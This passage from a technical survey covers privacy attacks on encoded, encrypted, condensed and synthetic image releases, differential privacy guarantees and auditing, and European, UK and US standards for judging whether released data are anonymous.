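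Two repairs to InstaHide failed. Blending in more public images made the attack work better, because many unrelated pictures average out to plain noise. Releasing only one encoding per image stopped the grouping, but a second attack, which assumes that the attacker has the public images, worked on single encodings. With k = 4, it identified all three public images in 69 percent of cases, and subtracting them left a near-perfect copy of the private one. *LDP-Slicing* (2026) also cites a later, different attack on InstaHide. Huang and colleagues wrote in a footnote added to their paper that its security analysis may need some revisions.

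Carlini and colleagues also used the data-processing argument to prove a limit on the privacy of any encoding that a model can learn from. The attacker receives the encoding of one of two datasets that differ in a single example, trains a model on it and checks the model's predictions. For some pair of datasets, this attacker beats a coin toss by an amount of order 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With 25,000 images, that advantage could be tiny. The theorem rules out cryptographic-strength secrecy, but it doesn't show that every encoding leaks enough to matter. The reconstructed photographs are much stronger evidence against InstaHide.

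### NeuraCrypt

The private encoder NeuraCrypt runs each patch of every image through the same secret neural network with random weights, adds a vector that depends on the patch's position, and shuffles the patches. Its designers also published a challenge in which the attacker must match a set of original images to their encodings, which are given in a different order.

In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched every encoded image to its original, for both 10,000 ordinary photographs and the 14,643 chest X-rays in the challenge. The attack worked at every security setting they tried and solved the challenge in under six hours on one machine. It starts with a network trained on other random encoders, which can predict whether an original patch and an encoded patch belong together with up to 80 percent accuracy on a balanced test. That is enough to match a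 few percent of the images correctly. Because the position vectors are the same for all images, the attacker can then undo the shuffling, which improves the matches. Finally, the attacker uses the roughly matched pairs to train a copy of the secret encoder. Each image supplies about half a million known values and the encoder has about 30 million weights, so around 60 correct pairs should determine the encoder completely.

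The attacker in this challenge has every original image, so membership is already known and the attacker only has to work out which encoding belongs to which image. A real attacker would not have a hospital's entire archive, but someone who knows a few dozen image-encoding pairs, perhaps from a former employer, may be able to reconstruct the encoder. They could then determine any scan's membership by encoding it and looking for the result in the release. Because the encodings come with labels, a match can also reveal the patient's diagnosis.

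The same reasoning should apply to the tissue images that Rojas and colleagues encoded, because each block position has one fixed secret matrix. If a block holds 192 numbers (8 by 8 pixels in three colours), an attacker needs at most 192 suitably varied pairs of original and encoded blocks to solve for that position's matrix with ordinary linear algebra. Their reconstruction test applies to an attacker without such pairs. An organisation that plans to reuse a key for years should assume that some pairs will leak.

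### Scrambled blocks

"Learnable" encryption schemes make images unrecognisable to people while still letting a neural network learn from them. One well-known version cuts each image into blocks 8 or 16 pixels wide, then uses a secret key to shuffle the blocks, rotate or flip them, turn some into negatives and swap their colour channels.

Neighbouring blocks have matching edges, so an attacker can treat the blocks as pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. *Security Evaluation of Block-based Image Encryption for Vision Transformer* (2022) tests an encryption scheme against jigsaw solvers, which do badly when the blocks are small and numerous or when JPEG compression has damaged the edges. Attackers had also trained networks to reverse the encryption. These networks worked on schemes that leave the blocks in place but recovered nothing from schemes that move them.

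MaungMaung and Kiya (2023), in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, tried to recover what a person looks like rather than reconstruct the exact picture. Their attacker knows the encryption method and the kind of picture, but not the key. They found that a standard image network rates two encryptions of the same picture as very similar, even when the keys differ. An attacker can therefore encrypt public photographs with made-up keys, train a generator to produce a plausible original from each encrypted version, and apply it to pictures encrypted with the real key.

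The portraits generated from encrypted celebrity faces often had the right gender, skin colour, beard or glasses. A classifier that checks 40 facial attributes was right 91.7 percent of the time on the original faces and 80.5 percent on the better set of reconstructions. The 80.5 percent is hard to interpret because attributes such as baldness and wearing a hat are rare, so always answering "no" to those would also score very well. MaungMaung and Kiya don't report the score for such guesses. The portraits themselves are more convincing, at least for the version with shuffled blocks.

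The generative attack failed on two other schemes. One shuffles blocks and scrambles the pixels inside each block with different keys, which left the generator with almost no usable information. The other, the oldest in the family, leaves the blocks in place. Simpler methods had already broken it in 2020, so a tester who ran only the generative attack would have wrongly judged it safe.

### Distance checks on synthetic images

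A generated or condensed dataset has no key to recover, so testers usually measure how close it comes to the private data. For each released record, they measure the distance to the closest record in T, called the distance to closest record (DCR). They do the same for a held-out set of real records not used to make the release. The release passes if it is no closer to T than the held-out records are, which testers commonly judge by comparing the fifth percentiles of the two sets of distances.

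A test based on the fifth percentile of distances to T can miss copies altogether. Suppose a release of 10,000 images contains 400 lightly retouched private photographs and 9,600 images that resemble nobody in particular. The copies make up only 4 percent of the release, so the fifth percentile falls among the other images, and the release passes if those are far enough from T.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) compared the check with real membership inference attacks, using tables of census records and bank customers rather than images. They ran three generators on three tables to make more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, nearly all of which passed. In each of the nine settings, they attacked 100 unusual records individually, using 1,000 shadow models per record. For some of these outliers the attack had an AUC above 0.8, although the releases had passed. In the setting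 with the most failures, the attack did equally well on datasets that passed and datasets that failed, so the check wasn't useful even as a rough warning.

The exposed records weren't all outliers. When Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 private records in one setting, the AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. Every release had passed the check.

Their most exposed record, with an AUC of 0.94, belonged to the only person in the table whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". The value appeared in 92 percent of the generator's datasets when it had trained on this person and in none when it hadn't. The synthetic rows with the value were not especially close to the real person in other respects, so a distance that weights every column equally missed the leak. The equivalent in an image collection might be a single scan with a rare implant. If the generator draws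 that implant only when the scan was in T, the implant reveals the patient's membership, even if the rest of the generated image matches no real patient.

*Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect this. It argues that any competent generator reproduces the main patterns of a population, and that traces of individuals show up in what remains after removing those patterns. In chest X-rays, pixel distance mostly measures the main patterns, such as the position of the lungs or the brightness of the background. *CheXGenBench* (2025), which evaluates synthetic chest X-rays, adds two better measures. One is distance in the features of a network trained on radiographs, and the other comes from a network trained to tell whether two X-rays show the same patient.

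#### A contest on lung scans

Direct tests on images sometimes find no usable membership signal. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams received 10,000 synthetic lung scan slices and 6,400 real slices labelled as members or non-members, then classified 2,140 more real slices. The eight submitted runs classified between 46.0 and 48.8 percent of these correctly, and the organisers' own method scored 49.7 percent. One team ignored the synthetic images and trained only on the real ones, in effect a blind check, and also found no usable difference between members and non-members.

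This is decent evidence that the release has no obvious leaks. But the methods Andrei and colleagues describe apply one trained rule to every slice, and none trains generators with and without a particular slice, so the contest didn't test what a calibrated attacker could do.

Another part of the contest combines four direct attacks into one privacy score, and some of the scoring choices are questionable. The score is 1 minus the average of four leak measures, so a release that reveals every member but leaks nothing under the other three attacks would still get 0.75. One measure is the share of training patients who are the best match for at least one synthetic image. Its formula includes no comparison with patients outside the training set, though even realistic new images must match somebody best.

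### An attack built on distances

The distance to a release is more useful when the attacker calibrates it for each image, as LiRA does for the loss. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) describes such an attack on synthetic health records. For images it runs like this:

1. Choose a distance, such as the difference between two images in the features of a trained network.
2. Make many shadow releases, half of them from original datasets that include the target image x. In each, record the distance from x to the nearest released image.
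3. Measure the distance from x to the nearest image in the real release S.
4. Guess "member" if that distance is more typical of the shadow releases that included x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boat on a trailer is on average 8.0 from its nearest neighbour in releases that used it, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10.0 in releases that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If both sets of distances follow bell curves and the distance in the real release is 8.1, that value is about 26 times as likely if the boat was used as if it wasn't. An attacker with a single cut-off for all images might have set it at 5, classing the boat as a non-member and every ordinary ship that looks like a generated one as a member.

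Attackers who cannot produce shadow releases can use a reference collection instead. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) describes a version that finds the nearest neighbours of x in the release and the reference collection combined, then counts how many come from each. A surplus of released images suggests that the generator put extra images near x.

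Membership inference is much easier on small datasets. *Validated Synthetic Patient Generation for Small Longitudinal Cohorts* (2026) tests synthetic blood-clotting profiles modelled on 23 pregnant patients. In each of 40 random splits, the researchers built the generator from 15 patients and held out the other 8. The uncalibrated distance to the nearest synthetic profile separated the two groups with a mean AUC of 0.97. These data are again tables of measurements, but a hospital with 23 scans of a rare disease should expect a similar problem.

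The distance to the nearest image is the wrong statistic for some transformations. Images condensed from noise by distribution matching depend on the private data only through class averages, so a direct attack should test whether the average of the released images matches the private class average better with x included. A nearest-neighbour search among the noise-like pictures from data-free distillation would probably find nothing, although LiRA on the student classifier exposed most of the canaries. The data-processing inequality applies to the best possible attack on the released images S, and a simple distance check may be much weaker than that, so a tester needs to attack both S and the classifier f trained on them.

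### Private data that only choose the release

An organisation can use its private images to select useful training data from a public collection and then publish the selection, in which case no released image derives from a private one. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked this process in *Curation Leaks*, using a public pool of 12.8 million images. The selection method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image and keeps the images with the highest scores.

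The attacker has the public pool and a list of candidate private images. The attacker guesses which candidates are members, runs the selection with that guess, and adjusts the guess until the result matches the published selection. This recovered every private image that had any influence on the selection, but many had none. In a set of microscope images of tissue, 98.3 percent were not the closest match for any public image, so this attack could not detect them. An attacker who identified the other 1.7 percent and nothing else would have a success rate of 50.9 percent. In a set of everyday photographs, 34 percent had no influence, and the attack exposed the rest.

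Wahdany and colleagues also attacked the other stages. When the organisation also published the similarity scores, an attack on 1,000 private CIFAR-10 images found 98.4 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate. Attacking the final classifier was much harder. The attacker had to plant special images in the public pool beforehand, and the best result with this selection method was 21.4 percent, for a private set of 100 satellite images. The comparison isn't exact because the attackers had different powers at each stage, but leakage falls from stage to stage, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. A second selection method, which averages over all the private images, leaked a lot for small private sets but almost nothing for large ones.

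### Pictures that look unlike the originals

Papers on image transformations often print the original and released pictures side by side. *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (2023) presents encrypted images with almost no visible content as "visual protection", but adds that they must also withstand attacks. Dong and colleagues compared their condensed faces with the most similar real ones. Thakur, Molaei and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for hospital records in *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models*. They found that the condensed records lie farther from real patients than real patients lie from one another, and took this as a sign of abstraction rather than memorisation.

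Such comparisons can reveal a bad release, for example by finding a recognisable face, but they are poor evidence that a release is safe. InstaHide's encodings look like static, but attackers turned them back into photographs. The public images in the selection experiment show entirely different scenes from the private ones, yet their presence in the release revealed members. Condensed records would be far from every patient's record even if their average revealed a missing patient. For the clinical records, the differential privacy guarantee is better evidence. Thakur and colleagues obtained it by adding noise, with an epsilon of about 2 to 3 in most of their COVID-19 and blood protein experiments.

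Exact matches also need a baseline. Massoli and Spagnuolo found nine synthetic hospital records identical to real ones that the generator had never seen. Some chance matches are normal when each record has only a few common attributes, so a handful of matches with training records wouldn't prove memorisation. Two photographs are far less likely to match by chance.

### When the content is the secret

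The national identity card archive includes everyone, so a membership test has no real non-members to use, and the secret is what the faces look like. Suppose the organisation published a cryptographic hash of each photograph, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who already had the exact file could confirm that it is in the archive, so the attack success rate would be 100 percent, but nobody could recover a face from the codes. In contrast, an encoding like InstaHide reveals the faces to people who have never seen them.

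Resistance to membership inference does imply resistance to reconstruction, under strict conditions. Take one photograph x, and suppose an attacker tries to rebuild it from S. Let p be the probability that the result is close to x when x was in T, and q the probability when it wasn't, because the attacker can sometimes guess well from general knowledge. The attacker can turn this into a membership inference attack by rebuilding the picture, comparing it with x and answering "member" if they are close. This attack has a true positive rate of p and a false positive rate of q. If no attack on S has an advantage above δ for x, then

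p ≤ q + δ

so having x in the dataset barely helps anyone to rebuild it. Yao and colleagues rely on this relationship when they describe membership inference as an upper limit on more severe attacks such as reconstruction.

The argument holds only if δ applies to the particular photograph and to every possible attack on S. An average success rate reported for one attack on f does not establish either condition. If a release let attackers rebuild 250 of 25,000 photographs perfectly, the average success rate could still be 50.5 percent, even though δ would be close to 1 for those 250.

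The value of q also matters because some pictures are easy to guess. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) averages all the handwritten digits with the same label and finds that the average "1" or "7" looks like a good reconstruction of many individual digits. Any encoding that lets a classifier identify the digit must reveal the label, which is only about 3.3 bits, so it can't prevent a reconstruction of that quality. By contrast, the average CIFAR-10 cat is a poor likeness of any particular cat. Neither the reconstruction stage of Chen and colleagues' attack nor MaungMaung and Kiya's measurements of facial attributes had a baseline of this kind.

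For the identity card archive, a tester should therefore give an attacker the release and full knowledge of the method, and have them rebuild as many faces as possible. A face recognition system can then check how often the rebuilt faces match the right people. The tester can compare that rate with the rate for faces guessed from age, sex and other details the attacker would have anyway. The tester can also leave a few hundred volunteers' photographs out of some trial releases to see whether a face is easier to rebuild when its photograph was used.

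## Guarantees, audits and legal tests

An organisation that publishes S usually wants to claim that no attack, now or later, will succeed on any picture in the collection. Failed attacks cannot prove this, however many there are, so the claim requires a proof about the procedure that computed S. Differential privacy is the standard form of such a proof.

### The definition

Let M be the whole random procedure that turns an original dataset into a release, so that S = M(T). Two datasets are neighbours if one of them equals the other plus a single image. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours T and T′ and every set E of possible releases,

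P[M(T) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(T′) ∈ E] + δ

When epsilon (ε) is small, adding or removing any one image hardly changes the probability of any release. The probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and up to 2.7 at ε = 1. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

The usual way to meet the definition is to limit how much one image can change a result, then add enough random noise to hide the change. If removing an image moves a published list of numbers by a distance of at most C, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number gives ε = C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/σ, for ε up to 1. With δ at one in 100,000, reaching ε = 1 requires σ to be 4.8 times C. DP-SGD limits each image's effect and adds noise at every training step, and each step adds to the total ε.

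### Why the guarantee covers every classifier

Suppose an outsider trains a classifier f on S, using fresh randomness r and nothing else that depends on T. For any fixed r, f falls into a given set of classifiers exactly when S falls into a corresponding set of releases. The definition's bound on the probability of that set of releases therefore also applies to the set of classifiers, and averaging over r preserves it. The classifier is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private too. This property, called post-processing, also covers a hundred classifiers trained on S, a search through S with face recognition software, and anything else people later do with the release, whether or not the organisation predicted it.

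The condition that nothing else depends on T is easy to break. If a teacher trained on the private photographs labels the released images, the guarantee must cover the teacher too. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) found a less obvious violation in *DPImageBench*, their comparison of twelve differentially private methods for generating images. Researchers often train a classifier on the synthetic images, check it repeatedly against the private test set and report the best version, which violates differential privacy and inflates accuracy. At ε = 1, accuracy fell by an average of 1.33 percent when the version was chosen by noisy private scores, and by 4.48 percent when it was chosen by synthetic images alone.

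### The limit on attacks

Let E be the set of releases for which some attacker says that image x is a member. The probability of E is the true positive rate when x is in T and the false positive rate when it isn't, so the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The same argument for the releases on which the attacker says "non-member" gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. Set δ to zero, add the two inequalities and divide by two. The left side is then the balanced success rate s and the right side is e^ε × (1 − s), so

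s ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| Epsilon | Highest possible success rate | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These limits apply to each individual image, including the mislabelled deer and the boat on a trailer. They hold even if the attacker knows the method and every other image in T. They also limit precision, because when δ = 0 no attack can multiply the odds of membership by more than e^ε. If one candidate in a hundred is a member and ε = 1, at most 2.7 percent of "member" verdicts can be correct.

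A procedure that publishes each photograph unchanged with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. So δ has to be well below 1/N for a dataset of N images. Recent evaluations follow Gong and colleagues in setting it to 1/(N log N). For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is about two in a million, and the procedure above would publish 0.09 photographs per release on average.

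The guarantee also limits reconstruction, which is the main risk for the national identity card archive. If an attacker could closely reconstruct a person's face with probability q when that person's photograph is not in the archive, the attacker succeeds with probability at most e^ε × q + δ when it is.

### A measured rate limits epsilon from below

Rearranging the limit on attacks gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

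As in the condensation dispute, an attack's success rate gives only a lower bound on epsilon, and a better attack may raise it. With δ at zero, a success rate of 52 percent implies that epsilon is at least ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. A rate of 50 percent gives a bound of zero, which is uninformative because epsilon is never negative.

When 500 of 25,000 private photographs were published unchanged, the attack success rate was 51 percent, which implies an epsilon of at least 0.04. That lower bound is correct but useless as an estimate of epsilon. Looking up each photograph in the release identifies 2 percent of members with no false positives, and no finite epsilon allows that if δ is one in a million.

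### Auditing a procedure with many runs

A lower bound is useful for catching a false claim. If a procedure claims ε = 1 and an attack shows that epsilon is at least 3, the proof or the code is wrong. A privacy audit looks for such a contradiction:

1. Choose a canary and an attack, including its cut-off, using trial runs. Then freeze them.
2. Run the whole release many times with the canary in the original dataset and many times without it.
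3. Count how often the attack says "member" in each group.
4. Replace the measured true positive rate by a lower confidence limit and the false positive rate by an upper one. The Clopper–Pearson limits, which come from the exact distribution of counts, are the usual choice.
5. Put these limits into the formula above.

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also applies the formula to the "non-member" answers, takes the larger of the two results, and reports zero if neither is positive. Its audit uses five canaries for each attack, so it divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among all the confidence limits. Reporting the best of five canaries without this correction would overstate the leak.

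Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack flags 200 of 500 releases with the canary and 5 of 500 without it. The measured rates are 40 and 1 percent, a ratio of 40, which gives an estimated lower bound on epsilon of ln 40, or 3.7. Using the lower 95 percent confidence limit for the first rate (about 35.7 percent) and the upper limit for the second (about 2.3 percent) reduces the bound to 2.7.

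The number of runs also limits how much privacy loss an audit can detect. If the attack is right about every one of 1,000 releases, half of them with the canary, the lower bound on ε is only 4.9. With 64 releases it is 2.1, even if the procedure releases the canary unchanged. A low result from a small audit may therefore mainly reflect the number of runs.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often use shortcuts, such as fitting a curve that assumes Gaussian noise and reading a higher epsilon off it. These shortcuts can inflate the bound, and the paper gives counterexamples in which the result is not formally valid. An audit report should state how it converted attack results into epsilon.

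### Auditing with one run

Running a release procedure a thousand times is often impossible. In 2023 Steinke and colleagues proposed an audit that needs only one run. The auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include each of many canaries, runs the procedure once, and guesses which canaries were included, skipping any that are doubtful. If the procedure is differentially private with δ at zero, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), regardless of the other guesses' results. The chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is then no higher than the chance of getting at least that many heads from the same number of tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the chance of a right guess is at least 83.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, so ε is at least 1.6.

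*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that one-run audits can give looser bounds than many-run audits. It tries to narrow this gap by adjusting the canaries' pixels so that they leave a stronger trace in the trained model.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, argue that the yes-or-no guesses throw information away. Their auditor has access to the noisy update at every step of DP-SGD and adds up how far the updates point in each canary's direction. These totals follow a bell curve, which is centred higher for canaries included in training than for those left out, and the gap between the two curves gives a lower bound on epsilon. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven epsilon of 8, the bound was 6.65. With 100 canaries, the method gave a higher bound than older methods did with nearly 2,500.

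They also planted three coding errors in a program that claimed ε = 8:

| Program | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | A 2025 refinement | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Images sampled twice as often as planned | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

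An audit exposes an error only when its bound exceeds the claimed value of 8. The oldest method missed all three errors, the 2025 refinement caught two, and the new method caught all three. In the program with doubled steps, the two older methods would have given bounds of 4.32 and 6.65, both below 8, so the claim would have appeared to hold.

This auditor has much better access than anyone who downloads S, because it observes training and plants artificial updates instead of pictures. Audits of released images are rarer. Gong and colleagues did not audit the twelve methods they compared because they found no suitable technique, and they called for research on the problem. *Canaries in the Bank* audits one of the twelve, Private Evolution, which uses noisy votes based on the private images to steer a public image generator.

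Modi and colleagues show that an audit's estimate of epsilon can fall far below the proven value. They changed DP-SGD so that it regularly drops the training images that look most like outliers, for example because the model gives their labels a low probability. The proven epsilon stayed the same and accuracy barely changed, but standard audits with planted images (canaries) gave an epsilon near zero. The researchers accept that either the true epsilon is lower than the theory predicts or the audits miss some leakage. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a mislabelled canary is the sort of image this filtering removes. However, canaries designed to evade the filtering also gave smaller bounds on epsilon than they did on ordinary DP-SGD.

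### What differentially private images are worth

The main objection to a guarantee is that it lowers accuracy. Most evaluations measure this by generating 60,000 synthetic images, training a classifier on them and testing it on real images. The table gives recent figures from three sources. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) uses no public data and first teaches the generator rough features of the private images, such as noisy averages. Gong and colleagues include methods that start from a generator trained on public images. *DP-SAPF* (2026) fine-tunes only the parts of a public model that matter most for the private images. Each row gives the source's best result in each column, so the two columns may come from different methods.

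| Private images | Public data | Source | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | *From Easy to Hard++* | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | Gong and colleagues | 74.5% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | Gong and colleagues | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| Satellite photographs, 10 classes | Yes | Gong and colleagues | 70.7% | 83.6% |
| Tissue samples, tumour or not | No | *From Easy to Hard++* | 84.0% | 84.3% |
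| Tissue samples, tumour or not | Yes | Gong and colleagues | 85.2% | 87.0% |
| Retinal scans, 4 classes | Yes | *DP-SAPF* | 44.6% | 46.2% |

Classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 images exceed 96 percent accuracy, so training on even the best private images lowers accuracy a lot. The tissue results are much better, perhaps because the task has two classes and over 260,000 training images. The retinal scans are the worrying case for a hospital, because several older methods scored exactly 25 percent, the same as guessing. Gong and colleagues found that public pretraining helps most when the public pictures resemble the private ones, and everyday photographs don't look much like retinas.

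Small choices can also change the results greatly. One method, DP-LoRA, reached 77.2 percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 in tests by Gong and colleagues. In the *DP-SAPF* experiments it reached 13.3 percent, which rose to 72.0 percent when the researchers fine-tuned only one type of weight matrix. An organisation that gets a useless result from one such method hasn't shown that a guarantee is impractical.

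Condensation can also provide a differential privacy guarantee. Thakur and colleagues condensed hospital records from Portsmouth to 100 synthetic patients per class at ε = 2.6. A model trained on these synthetic patients predicted COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.901 for the full data. The records were tables of blood tests and vital signs, though, and images are harder to condense this way.

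### The case for doing without

There is a reasonable case for a heuristic transformation when the only alternatives are a release with a privacy guarantee but 46 percent accuracy, or no release. Useful accuracy often takes an epsilon of 8 or 10, and at 8 the guarantee permits an attack that is right 99.97 percent of the time. Any protection at that setting comes from how the noise works in practice, which is also what a heuristic relies on. Modi and colleagues call the worst-case meaning of such values dubious and propose audited epsilon as a second target alongside the proven one. Aerni and colleagues' canary results support this view, since the best protection at 88 percent accuracy came from DP-SGD with an epsilon far too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

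The argument justifies using a heuristic, but not describing it as though it came with a proof. It is weaker for a public release, which cannot be withdrawn, than for a release under contract to a few named researchers.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, look for a cheaper proof instead. They blame the cost of DP-SGD on its noise at every step and on its protection against worst cases that, in their view, go beyond what preventing reconstruction requires. Their method works as follows:

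1. Start from a public image generator and train a small add-on to it on the private images.
2. Repeat the training on resampled versions of the private dataset, and measure how much the add-on's parameters vary.
3. Train once more, add noise once, in proportion to that variation, and generate images.

The theorem limits the mutual information between the private dataset and the generated images to a chosen budget β. If β is 0.1, an attacker who would produce a close match to some private image 1 percent of the time without the release can do so at most about 8 percent of the time with it. Miao and colleagues report that images made this way typically train better classifiers than DP-SGD images at matched budgets.

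This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy's. It averages over the datasets that might have been drawn, so badly exposing a rare patient could use little of the privacy budget. The theorem also assumes that the true variation is known, but the method estimates it from resamples of a single dataset.

### What a guarantee leaves open

An epsilon applies to whatever the proof counts as one record, which for images is usually one picture. If a patient has six scans in T and the proof covers one scan at ε = 1, the limit for the whole patient is ε = 6, and an attack could be right 99.75 percent of the time about whether the patient took part. *Canaries in the Bank* audits a guarantee for all of one user's images together, which is the kind a hospital would want. Papers also differ on whether neighbouring datasets add an image or replace one. Replacing an image means removing one and adding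 another, so an add-or-remove guarantee of ε can become 2ε under the replacement definition.

A privacy proof applies only to a program that meets its assumptions. DP-SGD proofs normally assume that each image is included in each batch independently at random. Modi and colleagues point out that many programs instead shuffle the images into fixed batches but still report the epsilon calculated for independent sampling. Published proofs can also be wrong. Gong and colleagues argue that DP-Promise, a well-known method for generating images, does not strictly satisfy differential privacy.

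A guarantee also covers only the dataset it was calculated for. Several methods in the benchmark start from Stable Diffusion, and the reported epsilon does not cover the people whose pictures were used to train that public model. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about groups. If the synthetic scans reveal that most of a clinic's patients have advanced disease, an insurer can draw conclusions about anyone who attended it, and could have drawn nearly the same conclusions if any one patient had been left out of the dataset.

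### European tests for anonymous data

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so organisations have a strong reason to claim that a release is anonymous. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, data are anonymous if they don't relate to an identified or identifiable person, taking account of all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques, from the EU's former working party of data protection authorities, turned this into three risks:

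- Singling out: someone can isolate the records of one person in the data.
- Linkability: someone can connect two or more records about the same person or group.
- Inference: someone can deduce, with significant probability, a fact about a person from other facts.

Showing that a membership attack on f fails would not be enough to satisfy this opinion. With a keyed encoding, for example, an attacker without the key might do no better than chance against f. Anyone could still isolate one patient's encoded scan and link it to the same patient's other scans, because a patient's scans look alike even after encoding. The opinion treats differential privacy more favourably, as a technique that may remove all three risks.

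The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the working party, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. Its list of evidence includes resistance to membership inference, attribute inference, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. A failed membership attack would therefore be evidence that f is anonymous, but would not be enough by itself. It would be even weaker evidence for S, which is a dataset and has to be anonymous in its own right.

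The newest text is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace the 2014 opinion. Under the draft, which follows a ruling of the EU Court of Justice, whether data are anonymous would depend on who holds them and what that holder can realistically do. The same release could be personal data for the hospital that holds the originals and the key, and anonymous for a university that has neither.

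Summaries of the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines differ on the criteria. *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, lists three, while PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) reports a new fourth element about identifying people by inference. The wording may still change, as the draft was open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

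The relative approach makes the choice of attacker a legal question as well as a technical one. A failed attack by someone with no private images might help to show that S is anonymous when one university holds it under contract. It would be weak evidence that a public download is anonymous, because people with copies of the scans can also obtain it. It would not show in either case that nobody can single out a record in S itself.

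### The United Kingdom and NIST

The UK regulator's anonymisation guidance, published in 2025, also covers singling out, linking and inference. It recommends considering a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge who wants to identify someone in the data and uses the internet, public records and ordinary investigation. LiRA is far more sophisticated than these methods, but it usually targets f, while the intruder has S. A failed attack on f therefore wouldn't show that S meets the guidance. Simply searching the released images for recognisable people would be closer to the test it describes.

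The regulator also published expectations for developers of generative AI in October 2026. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, compares them with the EDPB's position and finds that the two broadly agree but differ in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of sensitive categories of data.

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees. They help a buyer or regulator judge a claim of differential privacy by its epsilon, its unit of protection, the correctness of the software and the security of the original data. They have no legal force and do not determine whether data are anonymous. A failed membership attack can't replace a proof of differential privacy, and a heuristic release has no epsilon to assess. Even when a release has a proof, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence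 that the software is correct, since older audits failed to detect doubled training steps.
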